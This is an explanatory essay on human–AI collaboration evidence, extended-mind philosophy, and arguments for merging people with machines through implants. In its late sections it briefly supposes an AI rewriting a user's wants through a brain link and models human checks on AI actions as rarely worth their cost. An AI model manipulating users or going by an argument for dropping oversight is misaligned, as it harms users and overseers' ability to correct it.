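In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The paper's counts imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always copied them.

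| Who was right | The two imaginary judges | Physicians and CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63% | 64% |
| Only the stronger judge, or CORA | 27% | 23% |
| Only the weaker judge, or the physician | 7% | 7% |
| Neither | 3% | 6% |

The physicians would have reached 94 per cent accuracy if they had always judged correctly whether to trust CORA or themselves. They accepted correct advice in only 64 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 65 per cent of the cases where they had been right. Because CORA was usually right, they lost more answers by ignoring good advice (61) than by accepting bad advice (17).

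Telling doctors to trust AI more would not solve this. When physicians thought that a source supported CORA's answer, they accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent, but resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. The 35 per cent figure comes from just 23 decisions, but a fall is plausible because a wrong answer with a convincing source looks much like a right one.

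The overlap between members' errors limits how much a team can gain. If the weaker judge missed every question the stronger one missed, the pair could never exceed the stronger one's 90 per cent, but if they never missed the same question, they could reach 100 by always trusting whichever was right. A partner who is worse overall can therefore be useful if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell which one is wrong.

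If a person and an AI divide the work in advance, nobody has to judge every disagreement between them. Suppose the AI is right on 97.5 per cent of routine questions, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on 60 per cent of the unusual ones, so that it averages 90 per cent. If a person who is right 70 per cent of the time answers all the unusual questions instead, the average rises to 92 per cent. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs that divided the labour came closer to synergy, or achieved it more often, than those that did not. This is only a correlation, and researchers have rarely tested such divisions deliberately.

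### Trials with doctors

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

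In a second trial, the same group asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that none of these three trials showed that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

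Beginners gain more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which those with a language model named the correct rheumatic disease 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. The improvement is impressive, but a student who copied the model's answer would get the same benefit, so the trial doesn't show much about what the students added.

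How the AI presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses had a significant benefit.

All these trials used written cases or images. A doctor at a bedside also decides what to ask, notices how ill the patient looks and persuades the patient to accept treatment. Doctors might therefore contribute more there than on a case someone has already summarised.

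### Forecasts and stock orders

Two forecasters can average their judgements instead of deciding whom to believe. If their errors are unrelated, the average is more accurate than the better forecaster as long as the other's typical error is less than 1.7 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, that limit falls to 1.1 times. People and language models draw on much of the same news, so their errors are probably substantially correlated.

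*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested this with predictions about how new ventures would perform. No pairing of a person with a model did better than the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did alone, even when that model was paired with the best human expert. The pairings combined forecasts that people and models had already made separately. Professional forecasters and the best bots have since tied on Metaculus, which makes averaging their forecasts more promising but doesn't show that a joint team would beat either group.

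The clearest recent counterexample is an experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which participants decided how much stock to order without knowing future demand. People who saw recommendations from both a standard ordering formula and a language model did about 10 per cent better than either people with only the formula or the language model using the formula without a person, whichever did better. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). However, the experiment covered only three demand patterns, and participants were choosing between two sources of advice, so they could use each to spot errors in the other.

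### Programmers and the cost of checking

The non-profit METR ran the best-known trial with programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one.

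The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. They accepted less than 44 per cent of the code the AI generated, and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

A simple calculation shows why the acceptance rate matters so much. Suppose a task takes a person an hour. Instructing the AI takes 5 minutes and checking its work takes 25, and the person starts again from scratch if the work is no good:

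expected time = 5 + 25 + (chance of rejection × 60)

If 44 per cent of the AI's work is acceptable, the task takes 64 minutes on average, longer than it would without the AI. At 80 per cent, the average is 42 minutes. An automatic test that checked the work in a minute would reduce the average to about 40 minutes even at 44 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because the developers in the trial judged pieces of code, not whole tasks.

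The trial tested developers who knew their projects unusually well and used models from early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and newer tools. AI now seemed to reduce working time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4 per cent for the new recruits, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to join. Those were likely to be the people and tasks that AI helped most. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have discouraged people. Several developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

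Neither trial measured the AI alone, so they can't show whether the developers added anything. That comparison becomes more important as agents work for longer without help. Reading every line limits a team of agents to human reading speed, but the less a person reads, the more of the job they hand over to the agents.

### What happens to people's own skills

An AI system can improve someone's work and leave that person less able to work without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in a later exam without AI. Another group used a chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of simply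 revealing answers. This chatbot improved practice results even more and caused almost no harm in the exam.

A similar trial with university students compared ChatGPT with help from a human expert. The essays were about equally good, but the ChatGPT users did less to plan and monitor their work, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* contrasts this result with studies in which AI improved higher-order thinking, often by prompting students to question and compare answers.

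Experienced professionals may lose skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

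The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) rated millions of moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 and found that the moves improved after AI overtook the best players in 2016. Unlike the Turkish students, who could use AI to avoid training, the players used it to train between games and had to play without it.

The damage may also be narrower than people fear. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that practice mostly improves the task practised and has little effect on thinking in general. By the same reasoning, someone who stops writing code might lose that skill but keep the ability to reason about other things. Losing the skill would still be serious for someone whose job is to check code. No trial has yet followed people long enough to show what decades of using AI would do.

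### Does the pair count as one mind?

Some philosophers argue that a tool can become part of its user's mind without surgery. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compared this with a future player who has an implant that rotates shapes. They argued that if rotating a shape with the implant would count as thinking, rotating it with the button should too, because the only difference is whether the rotation happens inside or outside the skull.

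They made the same argument about belief. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. They named four features that make the notebook part of his mind:

- He consults it whenever it is relevant.
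- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there. (They were less sure that this one is necessary.)

A chatbot can easily meet the first two conditions. The third is a problem because someone who accepts everything a language model writes will adopt its errors, as some of CORA's users did, while a careful user who checks the answers first doesn't meet the condition. A new answer also fails the fourth condition because the user has never seen it before. An assistant that stores and retrieves the user's own notes fits the conditions much better. Clark takes a similar view of personalised AI. In an interview quoted by the writer Stephen Downes, he said that outside information counts if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

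In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model, rather than its user, could form an extended cognitive system with an outside resource. They connected a model to a searchable store of Clark's writings so that it could look up relevant passages before answering questions about his philosophy. They concluded that the model and the store did not form an extended cognitive system. Even Clark, who co-proposed the extended mind thesis, therefore does not consider a close connection to useful information sufficient.

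The main objection to the argument is that it confuses what thinking depends on with what thinking consists of. People need oxygen to think, but the oxygen in a room is not part of anyone's mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the objection in 2001, and *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) describes the boundary as still contested. Clark and Chalmers can answer that oxygen does no processing, while the Tetris button performs a step that the brain would otherwise perform. That seems a fair reply about oxygen, but it doesn't settle whether a step that replaces thinking is part of the player's thinking.

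Hybrid cognition only requires that the thinking be joint. A programmer who works out a design with an AI system, each correcting the other, meets that requirement on any reasonable reading, but a patient who copies a chatbot's diagnosis does not. An implant isn't necessary, since Clark and Chalmers point out that a person's memory would still be their memory if their connection to it were slow.

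They also argue that removing the outside part of such a system must make the system less capable, as removing part of the brain would. In trials where the AI alone does better than the pair, removing the person makes the system more capable at that task, though the pair may well be a hybrid.

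## Arguments for and against merging people with machines

Some technologists argue that AI will leave people behind unless they connect themselves to machines far more closely than a screen allows. The best known are Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ray Kurzweil and the AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. The main arguments against merging come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, who doubts that the connection would make people much more capable, and Susan Schneider, who doubts that the person would survive it.

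### Four advocates

Musk supports merging people with machines because human communication is slow. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he estimates that people convey less than one bit per second averaged over a whole day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many words. Speakers also have to compress an idea into a few syllables, and listeners may expand it into something different. For an AI that exchanges terabits per second, he says, communicating with people would be "like talking to a tree". Musk thinks a fast implant would let people keep communicating with AI, so they could give it a purpose. In his view, the reasoning cortex already works largely to satisfy the older limbic system, which drives desires for things like food and sex. He sees computers as a third layer that serves both, so a benign AI might simply try to make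 people happy.

Measurements of human information rates suggest that people are slow mainly because they think slowly, so faster electrodes would do little for healthy users. Musk's own figures also weaken the case for his remedy, since he hopes for perhaps a megabit per second by 2029, which is only a millionth of a terabit per second. Giving an AI a purpose takes very little bandwidth, because one sentence can set it to work for days. Musk concedes that having to be brief may help people work out what matters.

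In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species will clash if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He thinks people can either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control, or find a way to join it. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team.

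Altman uses "merge" for anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He says the merge has already begun, but his evidence is phones, search engines and social media feeds, and that loose kind of merging would not turn two competitors into one. He also describes algorithms steering people, and his own difficulty in resisting them, which gives little reason to expect that people would be in charge. People also fight one another despite belonging to one species. Altman still held to the idea in 2025, when TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quoted him as writing that "the merge happens slowly", and glia.ca's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists him as a co-founder of Merge Labs, the ultrasound company.

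Kurzweil has long forecast that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will link the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to computers in the cloud. He expects the cloud to act as extra cortex, not just exchange messages with the brain. This is the best answer to the objection about slow thinking, because the added cortex could do some of the thinking. But nobody knows how to make a computer work as additional cortex, and if the computer did most of the thinking, the result would be mostly a machine.

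In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, users of the company's technology would inhale charged nanoparticles, which would reach the brain through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense had raised $27 million but was still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up. The technology is at a very early stage, given that Kurzweil's forecast needs it within about a decade.

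Phoenix, who used to run the AI company Vicarious, argues that competition will push people to merge with AI. "Someone you work with will get it first," he told the TED conference in April 2026, according to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society. He expects others to hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the talk, adds a comparison with the origin of complex cells. About two billion years ago, one cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion and supplies its host with energy. Phoenix thinks AI will replace people if it stays separate from them, but could become part of a larger whole if they merge.

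He is probably right that competition could push people into getting implants they would rather not have. Suppose two equally matched colleagues want the same promotion. If only one gets an implant, that person's chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, so each has a reason to get one. If both do, they will have had brain surgery and each will still have a 50 per cent chance.

But competition favours whatever offers the best work for the price. An employer who can get better work from AI alone has no reason to pay for an employee with an implant, so the pressure to merge would last only as long as hybrids outperformed machines. The mitochondrion is also a worrying example. Human mitochondria have 37 genes, while their free-living ancestor probably had more than a thousand. The merger succeeded, but one partner became a component of the other. Phoenix's comparison gives no reason to expect that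 people would be the host.

### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence. Commenters on the LessWrong post *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quote his reasoning at length.

He begins with the risks of surgery, which include infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. He thinks a healthy person would accept such risks only for a very large benefit. *The dream of mentally responding to text messages and emails* (Confino, 2024) quotes a neurologist making a similar point, that "People like their skulls."

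The Parkinson's study is weak evidence about newer implants, because deep brain stimulators send current into the brain continuously, while speech implants only record. The MIT Media Lab's *Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale* describes work on tiny electronic devices that might reach the brain without surgery. Engineering is most likely to weaken this objection of Bostrom's.

His objection about the senses is harder to answer. The eyes already send the brain far more data than it can use, so an implant that sent more would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret the data. Those parts make up almost the whole brain. A device that replaced all of them would be an artificial general intelligence, which would work just as well outside the skull.

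One commenter replies that people convey information more slowly than they take it in, so an implant should start with output. But healthy people can already dictate. A better reply is that computers may for some time reproduce only some of the brain's functions, and meanwhile a hybrid could outperform either a person or a computer alone. This fits the trials in which people and AI did best together when the person was the stronger partner. However, this argument implies that hybrids would be temporary, and a commenter who favours them accepts that the organic brain would eventually be a tiny fraction of the mind.

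Bostrom also doubts that one brain could download knowledge from another. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, this is because brains have no standard format for representing concepts. Two people may both know what a violin is, but their knowledge is spread across different patterns of neurons that depend on what each has seen and heard. If a cable copied spikes from one brain to the other, the second person would receive noise. Words avoid this problem because each listener turns them into their own patterns.

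Software might learn to translate. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), a paper on AI and brain implants, reports that decoders trained on some people's brain activity transfer to other people and reduce the calibration they need. This is encouraging for reading brain signals, but writing a new concept into a brain is a different problem, because the software would have to work out which pattern the concept should have in someone who has never learned it.

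*Review of Superintelligence* (2016) finds it inconsistent that Bostrom dismisses hybrids but explores brain emulation exhaustively, since anyone able to simulate a whole brain should be able to build an interface to one. One answer is that emulation, unlike an interface, doesn't require keeping the brain's owner alive. In the method Bostrom describes in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, technicians freeze or vitrify the brain and cut it into thin slices. But the reviewer has a point, because a faithful simulation would be an excellent tool for finding out what brain signals mean.

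In the same article, Bostrom says that enhanced people could not keep up with machines, whose limits are far higher, and that smarter people would be overtaken sooner because they would advance computer science faster. He still favours enhancement, mainly through genetics and better institutions, because he wants more competent people to oversee the change.

### What a slow partner costs

Suppose a person's part of a job takes up a share h of the total time, and faster machines speed up everything else by a factor of s. The whole job then speeds up by

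speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However fast the machines become, the gain can never exceed 1/h:

| Person's share of the time | Rest 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose an hour-long job includes two minutes in which a person communicates with the machine and four in which the person thinks. An infinitely fast machine would cut the job to six minutes. If an implant also made the communication instant, the job would take four minutes, raising the maximum speedup from 10 times to 15. A competitor who used the machine without a person would finish almost immediately.

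The cap applies to each job, so an organisation can still raise its total output by running independent jobs in parallel. A company with 100 reviewers can run 100 jobs at once, and its machines can do other work while they wait for an answer. This doesn't speed up a long project in which each step needs approval before the next can start. Reducing h, the human share, raises the cap itself, and hybrids can keep up with ever faster machines only if that share shrinks towards zero. At 0.1 per cent, the limit rises to 1,000 times, but the person then has less than four seconds to consider what used to be an hour's work.

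Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, similarly concludes that there is a fixed limit on the number and complexity of decisions to which a user can genuinely consent, however good the machine is. His model assumes that the processing that makes a decision the user's own must happen in the user's brain, and that the brain can't exchange more information with a machine than it can process. Adding living brain tissue removes the limit in the model, but only because Kitamura assumes that engineers could add as much tissue as they liked.

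These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. The model is more useful for comparing exponential growth in AI ability with the single boost an implant provides. If AI ability doubled every year, an implant that made someone ten times as capable would keep them ahead of AI for only 3.3 more years.

A slow human check can still be worth its cost if it prevents a sufficiently expensive mistake. Suppose an expert's time for one check costs $100, the AI makes a serious mistake in one action out of 1,000, and the expert catches half of these mistakes. The check pays for itself if a mistake costs more than

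$100 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = $200,000

That would justify a check before the AI shuts down a power station, but not before it books a hotel. False alarms and delays raise the threshold, and in a contest that lasts seconds, waiting for a person may do more damage than the mistake. The threshold also rises as AI improves. If the AI made one serious mistake in 100,000 actions and the expert caught only a tenth of those mistakes, a mistake would have to cost more than $100 million to justify the check.

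People have a more lasting advantage in knowing what they want. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one knows their own preferences, which no amount of medical skill can supply. Such choices need not take much of the total time, and a person can make them without an implant.

### Would merging make AI safer?

Some advocates favor merging more for safety than to keep pace with AI. Strad argues in an Effective Altruism Forum post that if AI became part of people, its motives would be tied to theirs more strongly than programming could achieve. According to Muskwiki, Musk made a similar claim in 2016, when he proposed a neural link through which people would collectively be the AI. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him comparing the alternative to what happened when humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats and zoos.

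*Biological superintelligence*, another forum post, goes further, arguing that a superintelligence built like a human brain would avoid the problem of aligning AI with human values altogether if it came before other kinds of general AI. A commenter replied that brain interfaces good enough to extend the mind are unlikely to arrive in time. The commenter is probably right, since AI has advanced much faster than implants.

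A deeper weakness of the argument is also that a link between a brain and an AI carries information but doesn't by itself give them the same goals. The limbic system and cortex, which Musk uses as his example, work together reasonably well because they evolved in one body and die together. An AI in a company's data centre does not die with its user, and the company may have trained it to serve other goals. If the link can also write to the brain, the person and the AI may come to agree because the AI has changed what the person wants. To an observer, and perhaps to the person, this could look like a successful merge. Even an AI that adopted its user's motives would be no safer than the user.

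A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. An AI might be able to use brain signals to detect whether someone has understood a proposal or is uneasy about it, which would help it act on that person's real wishes. But a company could use the same signals to find out which messages manipulate people best.

Hacking is a further danger. In 2017 the FDA warned that attackers could reprogram certain wireless pacemakers, and about 465,000 American patients needed a software update. An implant that alters perception or mood would be a more attractive target than a pacemaker, and its user might not notice the attack.

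People disagree about how urgent the threat to mental privacy is. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in a Norwegian medical journal, notes that experimental systems already reconstruct words and sentences from brain data, and that some brain scans can reveal a person's political ideology. In a Politico report that SoylentNews excerpted, the law professor Nita Farahany argues that neural data need their own rules because they could reveal what people think and feel. The researcher Anna Wexler answers that neural data can't really reveal private thoughts yet, and that companies have other ways to learn whatever the data do reveal.

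Wexler seems right about current devices, since the decoders that produce fluent sentences depend on a cooperative user and a lot of training. But rules will be easier to pass before large companies depend on neural data. Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana have already extended their privacy laws to cover it, according to Al Jazeera's *رقاقة في الدماغ.. وادي السيليكون يخطط لامتلاك شيفرة عقلك*. *Superintelligence Superintimate* cites the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who think existing human-rights law has gaps here, and treats the medical benefits as well established. A sensible law would therefore restrict what companies do with the data without keeping implants from patients.

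Unequal access would matter more if the implants worked well. Musk told Axios that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", but even a cheap device would need surgeons and years of support. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until an implant can augment the children's intelligence. If only rich parents could do this, their wealth would give their children an advantage in ability. The children would also have had no say in the surgery.

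### Would the same person survive?

Keeping up with ever faster machines would eventually mean replacing the slow human part. The philosopher Chalmers (2014) accepts this in *Mind Uploading*, writing that to match non-biological systems, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", perhaps by replacing the brain bit by bit. Whether a person would survive that replacement depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

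Many advocates of merging hold a view that Schneider calls patternism, in which a person is in effect a program that the brain runs. On this view, a person survives as long as the pattern continues, whether in neurons or in silicon. Schneider rejects patternism. One well-known difficulty is that the same program can run in two places at once, but two separate people can't both be the original. In an essay for Nautilus, she warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

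Schneider illustrates the danger with a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, which *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"* retells. A chip called the jewel sits in a child's head from birth and learns to imitate the brain perfectly. Surgeons later remove the brain and leave the jewel in control. Until then, the brain and the jewel were having the same thoughts, and it is natural to say that the person was the brain. Destroying the brain would not transfer the person to the jewel, so the person would die, although friends and family would notice nothing. Schneider thinks that someone who gradually handed over mental functions to chips would also die at some point in the process.

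Chalmers defends gradual replacement with a different argument. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of someone's brain each month with a part that does exactly what the old neurons did. The person's memories, behaviour and train of thought carry on as before. No single operation seems to kill the patient and create someone new. If none does, the person who wakes up after the hundredth operation, with no neurons left, is the same person who had the first.

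Chalmers also presents a pessimistic argument. If a machine scanned a brain without harming it and built a digital copy, the copy would be someone else, because the original would still be there. Destroying the original could hardly turn the copy into that person. He is more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, in which a complete second thinker never exists alongside the first. Egan's jewel is a complete second thinker, so it doesn't settle the gradual case.

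Chalmers's argument also has a weak point. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains does not. Survival might likewise fade gradually, or end at a step nobody can identify. An experiment could not settle the matter, because a patient who had survived and a perfect replacement would answer every question the same way.

The argument also assumes that the replacement parts do exactly what the neurons did, so a person made of them would think no faster than before. To keep up with AI, that person would have to change how they think, perhaps drastically. A toddler survives becoming an adult with different beliefs, abilities and desires, but that change takes many years and happens in the same living brain. It therefore offers limited reassurance that a person would survive a change of similar size in a new material.

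How much risk is reasonable depends on the alternative. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* notes that some people want artificial brain parts to avoid the decay of aging. A dying patient might sensibly take a risk that a healthy 30-year-old should refuse. Current speech and cursor implants do not pose the problem, because they read signals from neurons without replacing them.

### Forecasts and the time that approval takes

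People predicted a merge with machines before most of the technology existed. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes Moravec as writing "This is the end" in 1987, when he believed that people were about to leave their bodies for machines. Altman said in 2017 that most guesses in Silicon Valley for when this would happen fell between 2025 and 2075, a range too wide to have been proved wrong yet.

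Forecasts about implants have been more specific. Fortune (2022) reported that Neuralink hoped to begin human trials that year, and that many experts regarded Musk's claim that implants could save humanity from AI as science fiction. The first operation took place on 28 January 2024, as Vance, in *The Merge*, relates. Later that year Musk said he expected someone with an implant to outperform a professional video-game player within a year or two, according to Fortune (2024). The record so far is:

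| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: implants improve memory and thinking in the 2020s | 2008 | Some memory gains in epilepsy patients, none shown for reasoning in healthy people |
| Musk: implants usable by people without disabilities in 8 to 10 years | 2017 | Still only in people with a disease or injury in late 2026 |
| Neuralink: human trials in 2022 | 2022 | First implant in January 2024 |
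| Musk: ten Neuralink users by the end of 2024 | 2024 | Three by January 2025 |
| Musk: an implanted player beats a professional in one or two years | 2024 | Best users about level with an ordinary mouse |
| Musk: perhaps a megabit per second in five years | 2024 | About 10 bits per second in 2026 |

Most of the missed dates were too early by only a year or two, but the forecast for speed is much further off. At the rate of improvement since 2017, getting from 10 bits per second to a million would take about a century.

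Medical devices also take a long time to get from the first patient to general use. William House implanted a cochlear device in 1961, and the FDA approved one 23 years later, in 1984. Modern deep brain stimulation took 10 years, from 1987 to 1997, and the Argus retinal implant took 11, from 2002 to 2013. If Neuralink's device took between 10 and 23 years from its first patient in 2024, the FDA would approve it between 2034 and 2047, and only for medical use. Approval could also take longer. A paralysed man received an array of electrodes in his motor cortex in 2004, and 22 years later no company had FDA approval to sell a permanent implant of that kind.

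Healthy people would have to wait longer. Musk told the podcast that he would consider augmentation once thousands of people had used the device for years with minimal risk. Neuralink had 2 users in August 2024 and just over 30 in November 2026. If the number keeps multiplying at that rate, it will pass 3,000 in the second half of 2030, and augmentation would start in the mid-2030s, after a few years of safe use.

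That is too late by Musk's own dates. The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) reports that he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and people to have lost control in ten. Healthy users would get their first implants several years after AI had overtaken everyone combined. Finding out whether an implant is safe for ten years takes at least ten years, although AI may help engineers design better electrodes and decoders sooner, and regulators could decide to accept more risk.
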